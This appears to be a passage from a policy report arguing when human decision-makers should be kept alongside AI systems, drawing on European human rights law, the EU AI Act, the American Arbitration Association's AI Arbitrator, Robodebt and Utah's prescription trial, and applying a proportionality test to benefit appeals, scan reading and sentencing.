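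Górski thinks an AI judge would fail on fairness instead. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to examine each side's arguments and evidence properly, a separate duty from giving adequate reasons. He argues that AI can't do this because it can't keep up with changing attitudes, which a judge needs to do when deciding whether an insult goes beyond the exaggeration the public accepts. It also can't weigh evidence whose parts affect one another in ways nobody could set out in advance. Finally, it lacks the feel for politics that courts need when they sometimes have to step in because the rest of the government has failed.

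Górski limited these claims to AI as it stood in 2023. The first two are about ability, and language models have improved enough since then that they would need retesting. His examples also show that human judges can fail this duty. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, the European Court found that the national courts had made no effort to analyse what the applicant alleged. His third reason would still hold if the technology improved, because it concerns who may check a government, and being more capable doesn't give a model a better claim to do that.

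Even if Górski is right, a person doesn't have to make every official decision. The European Court has long accepted that an administrative body can decide first without meeting all the standards of Article 6, provided that the person affected can appeal to a court with enough power to reconsider the case. A benefits office could therefore use a machine and rely on a human court to hear appeals. The invented tribunal couldn't use this argument so easily, because it is the court its claimants appeal to.

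### Where a person oversees the machine or signs its work

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk. Nowak points out that these include systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. Article 14 requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. But the article doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so one official could oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions.

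The Act's preamble is stricter about courts. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) cites the preamble's statement that final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

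The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that runs private hearings as an alternative to court, already has a person sign what its AI Arbitrator drafts. It announced the tool in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, and now uses it for commercial disputes as well. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the association considers the tool "not suitable" for complex disputes with live witnesses.

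Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side uploads its case and checks the AI system's summaries. The system then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The system also chooses the arbitrator, although either side can object.

The American Arbitration Association promises on its *AI Arbitrator* page that a human always decides the outcome, but its rules have both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the human arbitrator must review the case. The $2,500 filing fee covers both the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay. At a hypothetical $400 an hour, the whole fee would buy just over six hours of the arbitrator's time, enough to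 review a short file but not a long one.

Meliniotis thinks this kind of arrangement threatens human judgment more than full automation does. A summary shapes what the arbitrator thinks is important before she has read anything else, so she goes from writing the decision to editing it, and perhaps eventually to just publishing it. He would let arbitrators use AI for clerical work, or at most to help express conclusions they had already reached.

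He also argues that an arbitrator who asked a friend for an opinion would have to tell both sides and let them respond, and that the same should apply to AI. The association's users know about the AI and can correct its summaries, but they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. After the award, they can ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical and arithmetical mistakes. Showing both sides the draft would be an easy way to catch errors a hurried arbitrator might miss.

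The association says the tool makes cases 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes these figures to early testing. The claim began as a forecast, since the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Under the rules, the arbitrator also seems to cause little of the delay. The two sides can take up to 40 business days to exchange their documents, plus time to comment on the summaries. The award is then due within five business days. Removing the arbitrator would save about a week in a process that can last more than two months.

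### Where a person comes in after a complaint, or hardly at all

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation is less strict than Huq's attack on it may suggest. A machine may make a significant decision alone if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's highest court made the rule harder for companies to avoid by holding that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

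In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for lenders to automate decisions. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Commission's changes to the AI Act.

Britain has already relaxed its own limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and involve a human if she asks. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records. A British benefits office would therefore need a specific legal basis to automate a decision on a disability claim, while a landlord could reject a tenant by machine more freely.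 Either decision could leave someone without a home, so the type of data is a poor guide to what is at stake.

Meliniotis describes a suitable use of this approach in England's online service for money claims. When someone admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The relevant facts are mostly on a form, and a judge can correct a bad payment plan before it does much damage.

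Relying on complaints is more dangerous when people have trouble proving that the machine is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits looked as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government demanded money back unless she could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The scheme ran for years even though people could object. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 inquiry into the scheme as evidence that automated decisions can do large-scale harm when they lack adequate legal control.

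Utah went further and planned to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor in ordinary cases. The trial, announced in January 2026, would use a system from a company called Doctronic for people with long-term conditions. It covered about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system would renew prescriptions alone and pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

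A doctor has already chosen the drug, and many renewals get only a quick signature, so the trial may remove less human judgment than it seems to. Patients who can't get an appointment may also stop taking a drug they need. But 250 checks can't show that mistakes are rare enough. Even if doctors found none, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At an error rate of 1%, 20,000 renewals would include 200 mistakes. Having doctors check one renewal in a hundred from then on would cost little and give them a chance to notice if the system got worse.

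### A test for keeping a person

Constitutional courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test when a government limits someone's rights. The government must show that it has a legitimate aim, that the measure helps to achieve it, that no milder measure would do as well, and that the benefit justifies the harm. An institution that wants to keep a person in a decision could answer four similar questions:

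1. What good does the role protect, and for whom?
2. Does the role secure that good as people actually carry it out?
3. Would something cheaper secure it as well?
4. Is it worth the errors, delay and money, and who bears them?

No law sets out the test in this form. The adaptation and the three applications below are this report's own arguments, not statements of what courts require. Someone who gives more weight to accuracy or to recognition could follow the same steps and reach a different answer.

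An institution should ask the same four questions about the machine, because refusing claimants without a hearing harms them, just as a panel's extra mistakes do. Otherwise the test may seem unfair to people, since only they would have to justify their place. If the evidence justifies neither the panel nor the machine, the institution should prefer whichever arrangement is easier to reverse. The tribunal could close its panels next year, but it would struggle to rebuild them once the members had left.

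### Benefit appeals

Whether the tribunal should have a human decide an appeal depends on what the decision involves. Of the 10,000 appeals, 4,000 depend on recorded facts, 3,000 on disputed facts, and 3,000 on whether the claimant could "reasonably" work.

When an appeal depends on how many months someone has lived in the country, a panel adds very little protection if the person gets a clear letter and can correct the record. The system should decide these appeals, and a named official should have the power to investigate complaints.

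When the facts are in dispute, the claimant may know something that isn't in the file. Having a person question her helps keep the decision accurate and gives her a hearing. One official could do this without a full panel and leave the system to apply the rule. Suppose this costs £100 a case.

The last group is the hardest. Here the person helps to work out what the standard should mean, and a refusal may call for somebody to face the claimant and take responsibility. A claimant whom the tribunal pays has much less need of this. The panels could therefore hear only the appeals that the system would refuse. Suppose that is half of them, or 1,500. If the panels err in 12% of these and the system errs in 8% of everything else, the totals are:

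| | System alone | Divided work | Panels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions a year | 800 | 860 | 1,200 |
| Cost a year | £20,000 | £920,000 | £4,000,000 |

The divided arrangement causes 60 more errors than the system alone, and they affect the people whose appeals the panels hear. That figure is uncertain because the standard in those appeals is unsettled. If the interviews cut the error rate for disputed facts from 8% to 6%, they would prevent 60 errors and cancel the difference. If the interviews did not affect accuracy, the tribunal would have to decide whether being heard is worth £300,000 a year.

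On balance, the divided arrangement seems justified on two conditions. The tribunal should let the 1,500 claimants choose the system's answer instead, since they bear the risk. It should also return appeals to the system as Parliament settles what "reasonably" means. If 200 of the panels' cases depend on whether someone could work from home, and Parliament answers that question, the panels no longer have a special reason to hear them.

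### Reading breast scans

A radiologist who reads a woman's screening scan usually doesn't meet her or listen to her, and the woman may not know the radiologist's name, so the reading gives the woman no recognition. The role protects the woman's health, and a hospital can justify it only by the cancers the radiologist finds and the needless tests she prevents.

The Swedish trial doesn't show that software can read scans alone, so hospitals should keep one human reader for now. A further trial could justify dropping this precaution, starting with the scans the software rates lowest risk.

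The fourth question then depends on what else the radiologist could be doing. Suppose she would spend 200 hours reading 10,000 low-risk scans and find two cancers that would otherwise be missed. In the same time she could examine 400 women who have found a lump, perhaps 20 of whom have cancer and would otherwise wait longer for a diagnosis. If waiting harms those 20 more than a later diagnosis would harm the other two, she should stop reading the low-risk scans. That choice would still harm the two women whose cancers are missed, so the hospital should tell women how it reads their scans.

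A woman with cancer can reasonably want a person to tell her the diagnosis, but that person doesn't need to have read the scan, and neither does whoever investigates a missed cancer.

A large enough trial could justify removing every human reader from the scans, because a missed cancer usually comes to light. The appeals differ because no trial could show which meaning of "reasonably" the tribunal should adopt.

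### Criminal sentencing

A judge who sentences a defendant predicts what he will do next and also condemns him on behalf of other citizens. Several reasons for having a human decide apply here. The defendant can ask for mercy, the judge has to face him and give reasons, and she can resist a government that wants her to be cruel. The defendant is one of the people who benefit.

A human judge secures these benefits only with real discretion and enough time. A judge who reads out a fixed sentence, or one chosen by software, performs a ceremony but doesn't decide how much punishment the defendant deserves. Letting a machine pass sentence and a human hear appeals would cost less, but the state would then condemn people before any person had considered whether they deserved it.

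The drawback of keeping judges is that similar offenders get very different sentences. This mostly harms defendants, though a sentence that is too short may also harm a later victim. A judge could reduce these differences fairly easily by writing down a provisional sentence and then looking at the average her colleagues gave in similar cases. She could, for example, move halfway towards that average unless she can explain why this case is different.

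In the earlier invented example, moving halfway would cut the judges' noise from five months to two and a half, and their mean squared error from 29 to 2² + 2.5² = 10.25, below the machine's 17. The judges would still be two months too harsh, and some real differences between cases might disappear, but most defendants' sentences would depend less on chance.

Judges should therefore continue to decide sentences, with machines showing them when a sentence departs from the norm. This conclusion is firmer than the one about benefit appeals, because the state is condemning someone and there is no agreed measure of the errors judges cause. Someone who thinks only results matter can reject the first reason, but not the second.

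### Who gets a person

An institution that can't afford a human decision-maker for everyone has to choose who gets one. Suppose the tribunal offered the system free and charged £400 for a panel. On the original figures, richer claimants would be paying for a higher risk of error. But if a panel gives claimants recognition they are all owed, the tribunal would be selling something it has no right to withhold. And if panels were more accurate for some claimants, such as those with poor English, the tribunal would be selling accuracy too.

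Charging could also make the free service worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when the customers who care most about quality can leave, a failing service loses the people most likely to demand improvements. If ministers, lawyers and journalists always paid for a panel, they would rarely experience the system's mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that those who judge should face the same process, which is a reason not to let anyone pay to avoid it.

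Private contracts raise the same problem. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, asks whether companies will start writing contracts that require a human arbitrator. A large builder can insist on such a clause, but a small subcontractor may have to accept whatever contract the builder offers. For now, the association's rules let the responding side refuse the AI process and return to ordinary arbitration. But if the claimed savings are real, ordinary arbitration costs roughly one and a half to nearly two times as much, so a subcontractor with a small claim may not feel free to refuse. The AI process may still be better for the subcontractor than being unable to afford any decision.

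Letting everyone ask for a human hearing free of charge, as British data protection law does, is fairer in principle, but better-off people may ask more often. Suppose that 2,000 of the tribunal's claimants are well off and 8,000 are poor, and that 20% of the first group and 5% of the second ask for a person. Each group then gets 400 hearings, so a fifth of the claimants get half of the human attention. The tribunal's divided arrangement reduces this problem because the type of appeal determines whether a person hears it, so nobody has to ask.

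A right to human review does little for people an automated system leaves out unless somebody looks for them. Nowak describes a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households for aid and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach in rural areas. The geographic methods available to the government would have missed more, 55–67%. A household that a system never selects may receive no decision to appeal against, and an official who reviews only the selected households won't find it. The AI Act's rule on benefits also covers only public authorities and those acting for them, not a charity that decides independently whom to help.
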